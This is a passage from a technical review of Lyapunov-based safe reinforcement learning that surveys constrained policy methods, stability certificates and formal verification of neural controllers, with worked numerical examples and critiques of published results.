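One of the simpler constraints divides the budget equally among the steps in advance. With a budget of 5 and up to 200 steps, each step's expected constraint cost can be at most 0.025. The robot can almost never cross an obstacle on purpose, although the budget allows five crossings. The Lyapunov condition allows deliberate crossings because L measures the cost of the whole remaining run.

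A larger linear programme can find the best policy directly when the transition probabilities are known. On a 60 by 60 grid, this took over 9,500 seconds, compared with about 1,500 for safe policy iteration (about 60 rounds of 25 seconds each) and about 5,000 for safe value iteration.

When the transition probabilities are unknown, Chow and colleagues train separate networks to estimate the long-run objective, the future constraint cost and the number of steps left. They compute L from the last two estimates. They then solve the second step for a batch of sampled states and train a policy network to copy the solutions. They tested two such algorithms, safe DQN and safe DPI, on the same grid with budgets of 1 and 5, using either the robot's position or an image of the map as input.

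Both algorithms learned to reach the goal within the budget, in some cases with returns similar to unconstrained learners. They began with random policies, so the guarantee did not cover the start of training. Once they had found a safe policy, later policies stayed safe. The Lagrangian method often had lower returns and exceeded the budget more during training.

### Continuous actions

Choosing action probabilities at each state is much harder when actions are continuous. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) propose two approximations in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*.

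*Parameter projection* constrains each update of the policy network's weights. It replaces the condition at every state with a linear approximation averaged over sampled states. The proof above no longer applies, because the average can satisfy the condition even when some states violate it. With constant slack, the averaged condition is a linear estimate of the original budget constraint. Chow and colleagues point out that this is the same constraint as in constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017.

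*Action projection* keeps a separate condition at each state. A final layer of the policy network replaces the proposed action u₀ with the nearest one that satisfies

g·(u − u_B) ≤ ε,

where u_B is the baseline's action and g is the gradient of the estimated constraint cost at u_B. This is the action filter of the previous section with a learned critic in place of a model, so the correction should again subtract a multiple of g from u₀. The printed formula adds it instead, which would push the action further beyond the limit. With g = 2, u_B = 0, ε = 0.3 and u₀ = 1, the correct formula gives 0.15 and the printed one gives 1.85.

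Chow and colleagues combined both projections with two standard algorithms, DDPG and PPO, and ran ten random seeds on each of four simulated tasks:

- HalfCheetah must run without exceeding a speed limit, with a budget of 50 speeding steps in 200.
- A moving point must travel in a wide circle while staying inside a strip, with a budget of 7 steps outside it in 65.
- A point must collect apples and avoid bombs, with a budget of 4 bombs for DDPG and 2 for PPO.
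- A four-legged robot has the same collecting task, with budgets of 10 and 5.

The Lyapunov methods quickly brought the constraint cost below the budget, while the Lagrangian method tended to fluctuate around it. Action projection often learned faster than parameter projection and exceeded the budget less. On the circle task with DDPG, the Lagrangian method earned a much higher return but exceeded the budget more often.

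The best settings for each algorithm could also include *safeguard updates*, which ignore reward and reduce the constraint cost when a policy exceeds the budget. The results therefore do not show how much the Lyapunov condition contributed on its own.

Chow and colleagues used the same methods to train a simulated wheeled robot to navigate an office with a laser scanner and reach goals 5 to 10 metres away. The constraint cost was the robot's speed during collisions, and a run was successful if the robot reached its goal before using up the budget. The Lyapunov methods succeeded more often than the unconstrained and Lagrangian ones, both in the office and in a larger building with goals up to 15 metres away. But every method finished training with an average constraint cost above the budget, which Chow and colleagues attribute to approximation errors, randomness and a budget that was too strict.

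They then ran the action-projection policy on a real Fetch robot for 500 metres, in five repetitions of 12 tasks. The robot avoided people and obstacles, and sometimes stopped when it could not find a clear path. It also wobbled in a way it had not in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped. This shows that the policy can work on a real robot, but Chow and colleagues give no constraint costs for these runs and no comparison with another method.

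### What approximation does to the guarantee

The proof needs the exact L and an inequality that holds at every state. Suppose approximation errors allow a violation of up to e at each step, so that

d(x) + E[L(next)] ≤ L(x) + e.

The same chain of inequalities then bounds the expected total by the budget d₀ plus the per-step error e times the expected number of steps. In the example with a budget of 10, an error of 0.1 per step over 20 steps raises the bound to 12. With discounting, the bound rises by up to e/(1 − γ), which is 100e at γ = 0.99.

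Sources of error include the limited data used to train the critic and the assumption in action projection that the constraint cost changes linearly with the action. If the cost instead changes by 2u + 5u² in the example with g = 2, the corrected action of 0.15 raises it by 0.41, which exceeds the slack of 0.3.

As one remedy, Chow and colleagues suggest training with a tighter budget. Reducing the budget from 10 to 8 in the example lowers the slack from 0.3 to 0.2 and leaves room for an error of 0.1 per step over 20 steps. But the remedy requires a bound on the error, which training does not provide. They claim only that the policies from their practical algorithms nearly satisfy the constraint.

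### A barrier with adjustable caution

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021), in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, add a penalty that grows before the policy reaches the limit. Let ΔQ be the rise in estimated constraint cost when the new policy's action replaces the baseline's. For constant slack, the Lyapunov condition is ΔQ ≤ ε, where ε = (1 − γ)(d₀ − D). Their method, LBPO, adds

−β log(ε − ΔQ)

to the policy's loss. This term goes to infinity as ΔQ approaches ε, and a larger β makes the policy more cautious.

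The update uses only the gradient of this term at the current policy, where ΔQ = 0. That gradient is β/ε times the gradient of the constraint cost, so LBPO acts like a Lagrangian penalty whose weight grows as the unspent budget shrinks. With β = 0.005, γ = 0.99 and a budget of 25, the weight is 0.05 when the expected cost is 15, 0.5 when it is 24, and 5 when it is 24.9. With β = 0.02, each weight is four times as large. The update never evaluates the barrier beyond the current policy, so no infinite penalty stops a step from crossing the limit. A separate constraint keeps each policy change small.

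Sikchi and colleagues tried values of β from 0.005 to 0.02 and found that 0.005 worked well in most tasks. They tested LBPO on Safety Gym's 12 simulated robot tasks with obstacles, using a budget of 25 and three random seeds. In the four tasks with a four-legged robot, every constrained method earned at most 8% of the return of unconstrained PPO. The table averages their figures over the other eight tasks. A policy counts as unsafe if its constraint cost is over the budget.

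| Method | Unsafe policies during training | Final return, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 100% | 1.00 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 53% | 0.47 |
| CPO | 55% | 0.21 |
| Action projection | 49% | 0.30 |
| Backtracking only | 68% | 0.45 |
| LBPO | 6% | 0.38 |

LBPO had by far the fewest unsafe policies, and higher returns than CPO and action projection. Most of its unsafe policies came from one task, PointGoal2, where 34% were unsafe. Sikchi and colleagues found no safe policy for that task even when they trained only to reduce the constraint cost.

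The "backtracking only" method maximises reward while the policy is safe and minimises constraint cost when it is not. Sikchi and colleagues built it to test whether this recovery rule, which CPO and action projection also use, explains how those methods stay close to the budget, and they conclude that it does. The averages only partly support this conclusion, because CPO and action projection had fewer unsafe policies than backtracking alone, though their returns were also lower. The original code for action projection was unavailable, so Sikchi and colleagues tested their own implementation.

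They attribute action projection's violations partly to its use of earlier policies. Each projected policy depends on the previous one, so the program must either store them all or train a network to copy the latest, and the copying adds errors. They also varied the amount of data for the constraint critic in a small two-dimensional problem. With fewer samples, violations rose quickly for CPO and action projection, while LBPO was more robust.

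### Starting without a safe policy

All these guarantees require a safe baseline. Sikchi and colleagues got one by first training on the constraint cost alone, but a robot that trains this way in the real world may have accidents before the guarantee applies.

Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021), in *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*, try to make this early period safer. They add a set of networks to safe DQN that predict the probability of breaking the constraint over the next few steps. The spread of the predictions serves as a measure of uncertainty. While exploring, the robot picks the actions with the lowest value of

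λ₁ × (mean predicted probability) + λ₂ × (standard deviation).

A positive λ₂ makes the robot avoid actions with uncertain outcomes. The published value is −2000, which would make the robot prefer them. A transformer network gives the robot a memory of earlier observations.

On grids with fixed obstacles, Jeddi and colleagues report lower constraint costs than safe DQN at every obstacle density, and higher returns, especially when obstacles filled more than 30% of the grid. Their method stayed within the budget even in the first training episodes, whereas safe DQN did so only towards the end. The comparison does not separate the effect of the memory from that of the cautious exploration. There is also no proof that the method is safe early in training, because the networks that predict violations have been trained on little data at that stage.

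## What extra networks, data and verification cost

A Lyapunov constraint can require extra networks, extra data and, for a certificate, a check that covers every state in a region. The networks and data usually add modestly to the resources needed for training. The check can require far more resources than training, and most of the methods described so far omit it.

### Networks

A standard actor-critic learner trains a policy and at least one critic. The table lists what each method adds to these, excluding the slowly updated critic copies that many algorithms keep.

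| Method | Extra networks | Other parts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed V | None | Equations of motion |
| Lyapunov actor-critic (LAC) | None; the Lyapunov critic replaces the reward critic | None |
| Robust version of LAC | One, which generates disturbances | None |
| CALF | None; the critic is the candidate | Backup controller |
| POLYC, LSAC, LPPO | One Lyapunov network | None |
| LC-SAC | None | Recorded data, a linear model and the matrix P |
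| BLAC | One Lyapunov critic | Barrier functions, an approximate model, a Gaussian process and a backup controller |
| Safe DQN and safe DPI | Two, for the future constraint cost and the number of steps left | None |

The number of networks also depends on the underlying algorithm. Gill and Constantiescu's LSAC trains four networks: a policy, a critic for states, a critic for state-action pairs and the Lyapunov network, while their LPPO trains three.

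Kushwaha and Biron say that LC-SAC reduces computational complexity because it needs no Lyapunov network. On the 3D drone, its Lyapunov test takes 969 multiplications, plus a few dozen for the radial functions. With 17 lifted variables and 4 control inputs, predicting the next lifted state, Az + Bu, takes 17 × 17 + 17 × 4 = 357 multiplications. Computing z′Pz takes 306 for the present state and 306 for the next.

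LC-SAC's policy and critics have two layers of 128 units. A Lyapunov network of that size with the drone's 12 state variables as inputs would need

12 × 128 + 128 × 128 + 128 = 18,048

multiplications for one pass, and the decrease condition takes two passes.

LC-SAC's test and two passes through a Lyapunov network both take little computation compared with the rest of the update. For each sampled state, soft actor-critic (SAC) runs the policy twice and its critics and their copies six times in total, which takes about 150,000 multiplications, not counting the backward passes that compute gradients. LC-SAC's test adds less than 1% to this, and the two Lyapunov network passes would add about 24%, plus the work of training that network.

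The number of multiplications does not by itself determine running time. A graphics card processes the 256 states of a batch in parallel, so the number of separate operations can matter as much as their size. Kushwaha and Biron name their card, an NVIDIA ADA 4000, but report no running times, so their claim is based only on counting multiplications.

Fitting the linear model also takes little computation. With 38,702 transitions, the least-squares calculation takes about 31 million multiplications, roughly the same number as seven passes of a single batch through the network above. The setup probably takes more time than the calculation, since an engineer has to supply a working controller, choose the lifting functions and set the weights in the Riccati equation for each system.

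After training, the drone runs only the policy, at about 18,000 multiplications per action, whether SAC or LC-SAC produced it.

### Data

LC-SAC's recorded transitions add about 10% to the 400,000 training steps on 3D tracking and 2% to the 200,000 on the cart-pole. Methods such as POLYC, which learn the Lyapunov function V only from fresh runs, can need much more data.

To show that a trained policy is stable, the theorem behind LAC replaces Lyapunov's condition at every state with one average over infinitely long runs. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, try to show stability using only M runs of T steps each.

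Let c be the squared distance from the target, capped at some ceiling C, and let L lie between α₁c and α₂c for positive constants α₁ and α₂. For every recorded step, compute

L(next) − L(now) + α₃c(now),

where α₃ is also positive. Suppose that the average over all MT steps is at most −ε. According to the theorem, the system is then *mean square stable*, which means that the expected squared distance from the target goes to zero from every start in some region. The stated probability of this is at least

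1 − exp(−2M[(ε − 2b₁T^(γ−1))/b₂]²),

with b₁ = (α₂ + α₃)C and b₂ = (2α₂ + α₃)C. Here γ is not the discount factor. It is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how slowly the distribution of states settles down, with higher values for slower systems.

The term 2b₁T^(γ−1) accounts for the runs being finite and shrinks as they get longer. The exponential comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that the average of M independent, bounded quantities is far from its expected value. So the probability rises with M, T and ε, and falls if the system settles slowly or the ceiling C is high. Lowering C can make learning harder, because the cost is flat beyond the ceiling and a learner far from the target gets little information about how to return.

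A more basic problem is that the theorem's conditions contradict each other. The theorem requires runs long enough that ε is at least b₁T^(γ−1), which is (α₂ + α₃)C × T^γ/T. But over one run, the changes in L add up to its last value minus its first. L is never negative and starts at no more than α₂C, so the average change can be at most α₂C/T below zero. That is less than the theorem requires for any T, so no data set can satisfy both conditions.

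The published settings are M = 20, T = 250, C = 1,000 and α₃ = 0.005, and Han and colleagues' construction of L requires α₂ to be at least 0.01. With α₂ = 0.01, the average can be at most 0.04 below zero, but the allowance for finite runs is at least 0.12. In Han and colleagues' plot for a cart-pole, the bound climbs steeply once T passes a threshold. This can happen only if ε stays the same as the runs get longer, but the largest possible ε shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

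Their algorithm, L-REINFORCE, uses the average as a training objective. It extends REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient algorithm that makes actions more likely when low costs follow them. Of the values of L, only the first and last affect this average. L-REINFORCE therefore judges each action by the costs that follow it plus the value of L at the end of the run, so L stands in for the costs that would have come later. (The derivation multiplies the costs by α₃, but the printed rule omits this factor. At α₃ = 0.005, that changes the balance between the costs and L by a factor of 200.)

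L-REINFORCE adds one network to REINFORCE, which trains only a policy, and collects 5,000 fresh steps for each policy update. Training stops when the average passes the test for some α₃. Even with a valid theorem, choosing α₃ after seeing the data and repeating the test every round would weaken the conclusion. A test that wrongly passes 5% of the time has a 99% chance of wrongly passing at least once in 100 independent rounds.

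The only experiment used a simulated cart-pole with three possible forces. L-REINFORCE settled the system from several starting positions, while under REINFORCE the cart did not settle at its target and the pole kept oscillating. These runs are evidence for the learned policy, but the probability bound provides no further evidence for it.

### A certificate when the model is uncertain

Certifying a whole region requires predicting what happens at states the system has not visited. Berkenkamp and colleagues showed in 2017 how to obtain such a certificate when the equations of motion are only partly known. They start with a rough model and a policy that stabilises the system in a small region around the target. They then use measurements to estimate the model's error with a Gaussian process, the statistical method that BLAC also uses. This gives a predicted next state μ and a standard deviation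 σ for each state and action.

The central assumption is that the real next state lies within βσ of μ, for all states and actions at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. If V changes by at most K_V per unit of distance, then

V(next) ≤ V(μ) + K_V βσ.

Suppose V is 1 now and 0.85 at the predicted next state, with K_V = 6 and β = 2. If σ is 0.01, V at the next state is at most 0.97, so V falls. With the same prediction but σ = 0.02, the bound is 1.09 and the state fails the test.

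This settles one state at a time. To cover a continuous region, Berkenkamp and colleagues lay a grid over it so that every state is within τ of a grid point. They measure distance in the *1-norm*, the sum of the distances along each axis. Moving from a grid point to a state τ away has these effects:

- V(now) changes by at most K_V τ.
- The policy's action changes by at most K_π τ, where K_π limits how fast the policy can vary.
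- The next state moves by at most K_f(1 + K_π)τ, where K_f does the same for the dynamics, so V(next) changes by at most K_V K_f(1 + K_π)τ.

V therefore falls between grid points too if every grid point passes a stricter test:

V(μ) + K_V βσ < V(now) − Kτ, where K = K_V K_f(1 + K_π) + K_V.

If every grid point in a sublevel set passes, the set lies within the real system's region of attraction with probability at least 1 − δ.

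The predicted drop in V must exceed Kτ + K_V βσ. A finer grid reduces Kτ but requires more computation, while reducing σ requires more measurements from experiments. A finer grid and more measurements can't replace each other, because more computation does not remove uncertainty about the real system.

*Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) had used a similar test in continuous time, but for a fixed policy, whereas the 2017 method also changes the policy. In continuous time, V's rate of change depends linearly on the unknown part of the dynamics, so the Gaussian process gives the rate's mean and standard deviation directly.

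The stricter test can reject many states where V falls. One example is the cart from the opening section, with the policy u = −p − 2v, V = p² + (p + v)² and both variables between −1 and 1. The constants are K_V = 6, K_f = 1.1 and K_π = 2, which gives K = 25.8. With τ = 0.01, V must fall by more than 0.258 at every grid point, even if the model is exact. At p = 1, v = 0 it falls by only 0.19. V falls at every state except the target, but only grid points near two corners of the square pass the test.

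This is because K adds up worst cases that never occur together. In this example the drop in V changes by at most 0.56 per unit of distance, so a margin of 0.0056 would be enough, which is 1/46 of what the test requires. Berkenkamp and colleagues reduce this excess in their experiment by using constants for V that hold locally.

Close to the target, V is smaller than Kτ, so the test fails there however good the policy is. The method therefore assumes from the start that the small initial region is safe, and the certificate depends on this assumption.

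### Growing the safe region

The learner then enlarges the region it can certify by repeating these steps:

1. Adjust the policy and find the largest c for which every grid point with V ≤ c passes the test.
2. Consider the states in that sublevel set, and the actions there for which the upper bound on V(next) is at most c. Among these, pick the state and action whose outcome is most uncertain.
3. Use the current policy to drive the system to that state, try the action and add the result to the Gaussian process.

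A trial action may raise V as long as the next state stays in the sublevel set, from which the current policy can bring the system back. This restricts exploration less than Perkins and Barto's rule that every action must lower V.

Berkenkamp and colleagues also prove a guarantee on exploration, under further assumptions about how smooth the model's error is. After a finite number of measurements, the learner finds at least as many safe state-action pairs as one that already knew V(next) to within a chosen accuracy throughout the safe set. The proof assumes that the first step finds the best allowed policy, which is intractable to compute. In practice, they train a neural network with a Lagrangian penalty and then compute c for the resulting policy. If the safe region shrinks, the learner can return to the previous policy. This version keeps the safety guarantee but loses the exploration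 guarantee.

The method was tested on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to recover from large angles. The initial model underestimated the pendulum's mass and left out friction, so the policy derived from it pushed too gently and was stable only in a small region. The new policy was a network with two layers of 32 units, and the policy's value function served as the Lyapunov function V. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably and still lay inside the true region of attraction. Control had also improved, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

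In the experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues fix β at 2 instead of using the theorem's values, which are so conservative that learning would be slow. The bound then holds with high confidence at each state separately, but not at every state simultaneously. If the errors in one variable were normally distributed, they would exceed the bound on the unfavourable side at about 2% of states.

The check does not have to run in real time, because a certified policy can control the pendulum for as long as necessary while a computer checks the next policy. This helps when a check takes minutes or hours, but checking a grid soon takes much longer.

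### How fast a grid grows

The table assumes a region in which each variable runs from −1 to 1, with τ = 0.01. In d dimensions, the corner of a grid cell is d/2 times the grid spacing from the cell's centre in the 1-norm. Setting this distance to τ gives a spacing of 2τ/d and a grid of (d/τ)^d points. The last column assumes a computer that tests a billion points per second.

| State variables | Spacing | Grid points | Time |
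|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 40,000 | 0.00004 seconds |
| 4 | 0.005 | 2.6 × 10^10 | 26 seconds |
| 6 | 0.0033 | 4.7 × 10^16 | 1.5 years |
| 12 | 0.0017 | 9 × 10^36 | 3 × 10^20 years |

A drone moving in three dimensions has twelve variables, compared with the pendulum's two, and faster computers cannot make up for that difference. A coarser grid doesn't solve the problem either, because it raises the margin Kτ, which was already too large for the cart at τ = 0.01. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest an adaptive grid, with small cells only where the test narrowly passes or fails.

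### Ruling out whole boxes

Formal verifiers avoid the uniform grid by proving the condition for a whole box of states in one calculation. They split a box only if the calculation is inconclusive.

For the cart, V falls by 0.19p² + 0.18pv + 0.18v² in one step. In the box where p and v are both between 0.4 and 0.6, each term is smallest at p = v = 0.4, so the drop is at least 0.088. This one calculation covers the area of 400 cells in the grid above. If v is instead between −0.6 and −0.4, the middle term can be as low as −0.0648, and adding the smallest values of the three terms gives a lower bound of −0.0056. This bound is too low because the three terms never reach their smallest values at the same state. Splitting the box at p = 0.5 raises the bound to 0.0052 in one half and 0.0115 in the other, so V falls throughout the box.

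Chang and colleagues use a constraint solver called a *satisfiability solver* as a falsifier. It discards boxes that cannot contain a violation and keeps splitting the others until it finds a violation or has no boxes left. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses such a solver to check a candidate that adds a neural network to a quadratic form.

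These solvers scale poorly as the formulas get more complicated. Yang, Dai and colleagues note in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) that the policy, the dynamics and V are nested inside one another, and that methods based on satisfiability solvers had produced only simple controllers. Mixed-integer programming, which divides the problem into linear pieces, handles larger networks better. But it needs a piecewise linear approximation of the dynamics, so it cannot verify a general nonlinear system directly.

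Yang and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, the verifier from the tutorial described in the opening section. It bounds each nonlinear operation with one straight line above and one below, and carries these bounds through the whole calculation. For example, a common network unit outputs max(0, x). If x is between −1 and 3, the output is at least 0 and at most 0.75(x + 1).

Linear bounds preserve information about how quantities depend on each other, which simple intervals do not. If x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds x − x between −1 and 1, but subtracting the linear expressions gives exactly 0. The calculation also suits graphics cards, which can compute bounds for many boxes at once.

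*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) tightens the bounds further with Taylor expansions, which start from a function's value and slope at one point and add a bound on its curvature. A Lipschitz grid assumes the worst possible slope everywhere. The Taylor bound is tighter in a small box because it uses the actual slope and assumes the worst only for the curvature, which has little effect there.

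Better bounds reduce the number of boxes, but the number still grows exponentially with dimension. Halving a box along each of 12 axes produces 4,096 smaller boxes. This splitting method, called branch-and-bound, works well only if large parts of the region need few splits.

### Verification times

Yang and colleagues also save work by using the test from the opening section, which covers only the part of a box where V is below a threshold. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box, and then certified the largest sublevel set that fitted inside it.

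This can also certify a larger region. For example, suppose a system shrinks every state variable by 10% per step, V is the squared distance from the target, and each variable lies between −1 and 1. In two dimensions, the older approach certifies a disc covering 79% of the square, although every state in the square qualifies for certification. In twelve dimensions, it would certify a ball filling only 0.03% of the box.

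Their method can also handle *output feedback*, where the controller receives sensor readings instead of the full state. It then needs another network, an observer, to estimate the state from them. The verifier has to cover combinations of the true state and the estimation error, which doubles the number of variables.

Training can make the final check easier. Yang and colleagues train on counterexamples, which removes violations but doesn't tighten the verifier's bounds. The verifier may therefore still need to split the region into a huge number of boxes to prove a condition that already holds. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, compute the training loss from the bounds. They train on boxes that together cover the whole region, and the loss penalises each box where the bound still allows a violation. After each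 round, the program splits the boxes that fail, along whichever axis lowers the loss most. The final verifier can then start from these boxes.

An extra loss term keeps the certified region large. Without it, training could succeed by making V exceed the threshold almost everywhere, leaving almost nothing to check.

Both methods were tried on a drone that moves in a vertical plane, a system that normally has six state variables. The table compares the final checks.

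| Drone in a vertical plane | Time, Yang and colleagues | Time, Shi and colleagues | Growth in certified region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full state available | 1.1 hours | 49 seconds | 16-fold |
| Output feedback | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 164-fold |

Shi and colleagues certify a much larger region in far less time. However, their method moves part of the work into training, which has to compute bounds for the boxes at every update, and the times in the table do not include this. By the estimate above, a uniform grid with τ = 0.01 would take 1.5 years for six variables, though that estimate assumes a different test and region.

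The area around the target remains hard to verify because the drop in V goes to zero there, so even a small error in a bound can hide it. Yang and colleagues direct the verifier to split boxes at the target. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) proves the decrease near the target by bounding how far the system departs from a simpler one, and uses a satisfiability solver or α,β-CROWN for the rest of the region. Together, the two parts prove convergence to the target itself.

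Unlike a model-free learner, LC-SAC has a linear model whose equations a verifier could use. If the drone used the Riccati controller, one eigenvalue calculation on a 17 × 17 matrix would show whether V falls everywhere in that model. V is still quadratic under LC-SAC, but the policy is a neural network, so a verifier would have to search a region with 12 state variables. Even a successful search would certify the policy only for the linear model.

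## Why the constraint makes policies conservative, and how it is relaxed

A policy that passes every check in the previous section is *conservative* if it has a lower return or a smaller operating range because the constraint excludes better policies that are also stable. The loss can come from a V that suits only some stable policies, a margin that is too large, a sublevel set that is too small, an allowance for errors that never occur, or a target that moves. These causes need different remedies, and poor training can also produce a policy that looks conservative.

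### A fixed V rejects stable policies

One example is the cart with V = p² + pv + v² and the policy u = −4p − v. This policy pulls hard towards the spot and brakes weakly, so the cart overshoots and swings back and forth before it settles. The policy is exponentially stable, and the swings shrink by about 3% per step.

At p = 1, v = −2, the cart is already moving toward the spot, and the policy speeds it up further. V rises from 3 to 3.72 in one step, peaks near 4.64 at step four, and is below 3 again by step eight. Under this policy, V rises from states in 34% of the directions in the (p, v) plane. In the worst of these directions, V triples and takes 13 steps to fall below its starting value.

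A learner that must lower this V at every step can never use the policy. Changing one coefficient to give 4p² + pv + v² would allow it, because under that policy the new function falls by exactly 6% on every step from any state. But the new function rules out the policy u = −p − 2v from the opening section, because under that policy the function rises from 6 to 6.1 on the step from (1, 1). The old function allows u = −p − 2v, so each function allows only one of these two stable policies.

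This is the main argument for learning V together with the policy, as POLYC does. V can then adapt to whichever stable policy earns the most reward, but this requires an extra network and brings the fitting problems described earlier. Chang and Gao also allow V to rise in small scattered patches. The policy here would still fail, because its violations cover a third of the plane.

### Testing the decrease over several steps

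The other remedy keeps the simple V but requires it to decrease over several steps instead of at every step. Under u = −4p − v, this V falls by at least 26% over 14 steps from any starting state, so a test that compares only its values at the start and after 14 steps would accept the policy. Perkins and Barto did something similar with their one-second pendulum actions, checking the energy only at the end of each action.

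Ahmadi and Parrilo (2008), in *Non-monotonic Lyapunov functions for stability of discrete time nonlinear and switched systems*, work out conditions of this kind. Write V(0), V(1) and V(2) for the values now, one step later and two steps later. Their simplest condition is

τ[V(2) − V(0)] + [V(1) − V(0)] < 0,

for some fixed τ ≥ 0. At τ = 0 this is the ordinary decrease condition. For a positive τ, V may rise on the next step if it is low enough on the one after. At least one of the next two values must be below the present one, so V keeps reaching new lows.

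Their example has one state variable x. Each step multiplies x by a factor that depends on its size:

| Size of x | Factor |
|---|---|
| below 6 | 0.5 |
| 6 to 7 | 1.5 |
| 7 to 9 | 0.75 |
| 9 or more | 0.4 |

The state starts at 8.4, goes to 6.3, 9.45 and 3.78, and then moves towards zero. No quadratic V falls at every step, because the state sometimes moves away from zero. V doesn't always fall over two steps either, since 9.45 is above 8.4. But V = |x| meets the combined condition for any τ between 1.25 and 2. With τ = 1.5, the left-hand side is −0.525 at 8.4 and −0.63 at 6.3.

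A function that meets this condition is an ordinary Lyapunov function in disguise. Rearranging gives (1 + τ)V(0) > V(1) + τV(2). Adding τV(1) to both sides gives

(1 + τ)V(0) + τV(1) > (1 + τ)V(1) + τV(2),

so the combination W = (1 + τ)V(now) + τV(next) falls at every step. In the example W goes from 30.45 to 29.93 and then 29.30. The gain is in simplicity. Ahmadi and Parrilo need two unknowns, the slope of V and τ, whereas their ordinary piecewise quadratic function for the same system needs ten. W is complicated because it contains the system's own dynamics, and nobody has to design that part.

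They also give a version with two different functions, one for the change over one step and one for the change over two steps. This version contains no product of unknowns, so a standard convex solver can search for both functions together.

### Generalized certificates for learned policies

Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, apply the idea to trained neural policies. Their condition looks M steps ahead:

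[σ₁V(1) + σ₂V(2) + … + σ_M V(M)] / M < V(0),

where the weights σ are never negative and average at least 1. The weights may depend on the state. If every one of the next M values were at least V(0), the left-hand side would be too, so at least one must be lower. Jump to that state, apply the condition again, and V falls along a sequence of states at most M steps apart. Between them the state cannot stray far, because each step can stretch its distance from the target by at most a fixed factor. (The printed proof assumes that a lower V means a smaller distance, which need not hold. An argument with a shell around the target, like the one in the opening section, repairs it.)

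For the cart under u = −4p − v, M must be at least 13, because from some states V stays above its starting value for 12 steps.

They also give a formula for turning such a V into an ordinary Lyapunov function, which sums V over the current state and the next M − 1 states with weights 1, β, β² and so on, for a small enough β. The proof omits a term, and the formula can fail. With two steps, σ = (0.4, 1.6) and β = 0.1, V values of 1, 3 and 0.4 at successive states satisfy the generalized condition, but the sum rises from 1.3 to 3.04. Ahmadi and Parrilo's construction works for fixed weights. In this example it is V(now) + 0.8V(next), which falls from 3.4 to 3.32.

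Long and colleagues motivate their multi-step stability test with the system x(next) = 2x + u and the cost x² + u². The optimal discounted policy is stable for any discount factor above 1/3, but an existing one-step test certifies it only above 0.809. Their two-step test certifies it above 0.623, and the threshold approaches 1/3 as the test uses more steps.

This gap arises because the tests replace the exact policy with looser inequalities, not because of the one-step decrease condition. The candidate is the value function plus a quadratic correction, and with one state variable both are multiples of x². Any multiple of x² falls at every step whenever the policy is stable, so the decrease condition holds for every discount factor above 1/3. A sufficient test can therefore be conservative even when its candidate decreases under every stable policy.

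The evidence from nonlinear systems is more relevant. Long and colleagues studied policies trained with standard algorithms to swing up a pendulum and a cart-pole. They formed V by adding a learned correction to the policy's value function, and used another network to choose the weights. The pendulum's motor can supply only a fifth of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal, so the pendulum must swing away from upright before it can reach that position.

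The condition held at all 10,000 test states for the pendulum (M = 15) and all 1,000,000 for the cart-pole (M = 20). These states were sampled at random from outside a ball around the target, with a radius of 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart-pole. The result is therefore strong evidence that the condition holds almost everywhere outside the ball, but it does not prove it. Training took about 40 minutes for the pendulum and 4 hours for the cart-pole on one workstation.

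In a separate experiment, V and the policy were trained together with fixed weights, and the result was checked with the α,β-CROWN verifier. The table gives the size of the certified region.

| System | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a strong motor | 42.9 | 76.7 | 89.6 |
| Path tracking | 21.8 | 23.4 | 23.9 |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 103.3 | 109.5 | 113.5 |

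The certified region doubled for the pendulum and grew by about 10% for the other two systems. Changing the shape of V can matter as much. With the one-step condition, the PLNet design described earlier certified a region of size 132 on a pendulum with the same training square, but only 13.6 on path tracking. The comparison is rough because the studies used different training procedures, but neither remedy gave the larger region on both systems.

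With a longer horizon, the verifier has to bound every intermediate state, and Long and colleagues report that this takes longer. A model's errors build up over the steps, so a 15-step prediction needs a more accurate model than a one-step prediction. A model-free learner needs data from 15 consecutive steps under its current policy, which makes old data less useful.

The state can also leave the sublevel set and come back. If an engineer chose the set to keep the cart away from a wall, the set no longer guarantees this unless a separate check covers the time the state spends outside it. Long and colleagues include such a check for the edges of the verified box.

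When V is part of the cost, a discount factor above zero can also let the policy accept temporary rises in V. *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* penalizes every rise in an approximate CLF, W, but with such a discount factor the learner may accept a rise that leads to larger falls later. The function that decreases under a successful policy is then W + γJ, where J is the policy's discounted total of the new cost, so training in effect corrects W.

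The paper tests this on a simulated pendulum with increasingly tight motor limits. Its W came from a method that ignores such limits and favours swinging straight up. W became a worse guide as the motor weakened, but with a suitable discount factor the learner still quickly found a stabilising policy at every limit.

### Margins leave less choice

A margin makes the system settle faster and protects against model error, but it also takes actions away. With the cart at rest at p = 1 and V = p² + pv + v², an action u gives V(next) = 1 + 0.1u + 0.01u². The allowed accelerations are then:

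| Margin η | Allowed u |
|---|---|
| 0 | −10 to 0 |
| 0.1 | −8.87 to −1.13 |
| 0.2 | −7.24 to −2.76 |
| 0.25 | −5 only |
| above 0.25 | none |

At η = 0.25 only one action is left there, so the reward has no influence on what the policy does. If the motor is limited to accelerations between −1 and 1, this already happens at η = 0.09.

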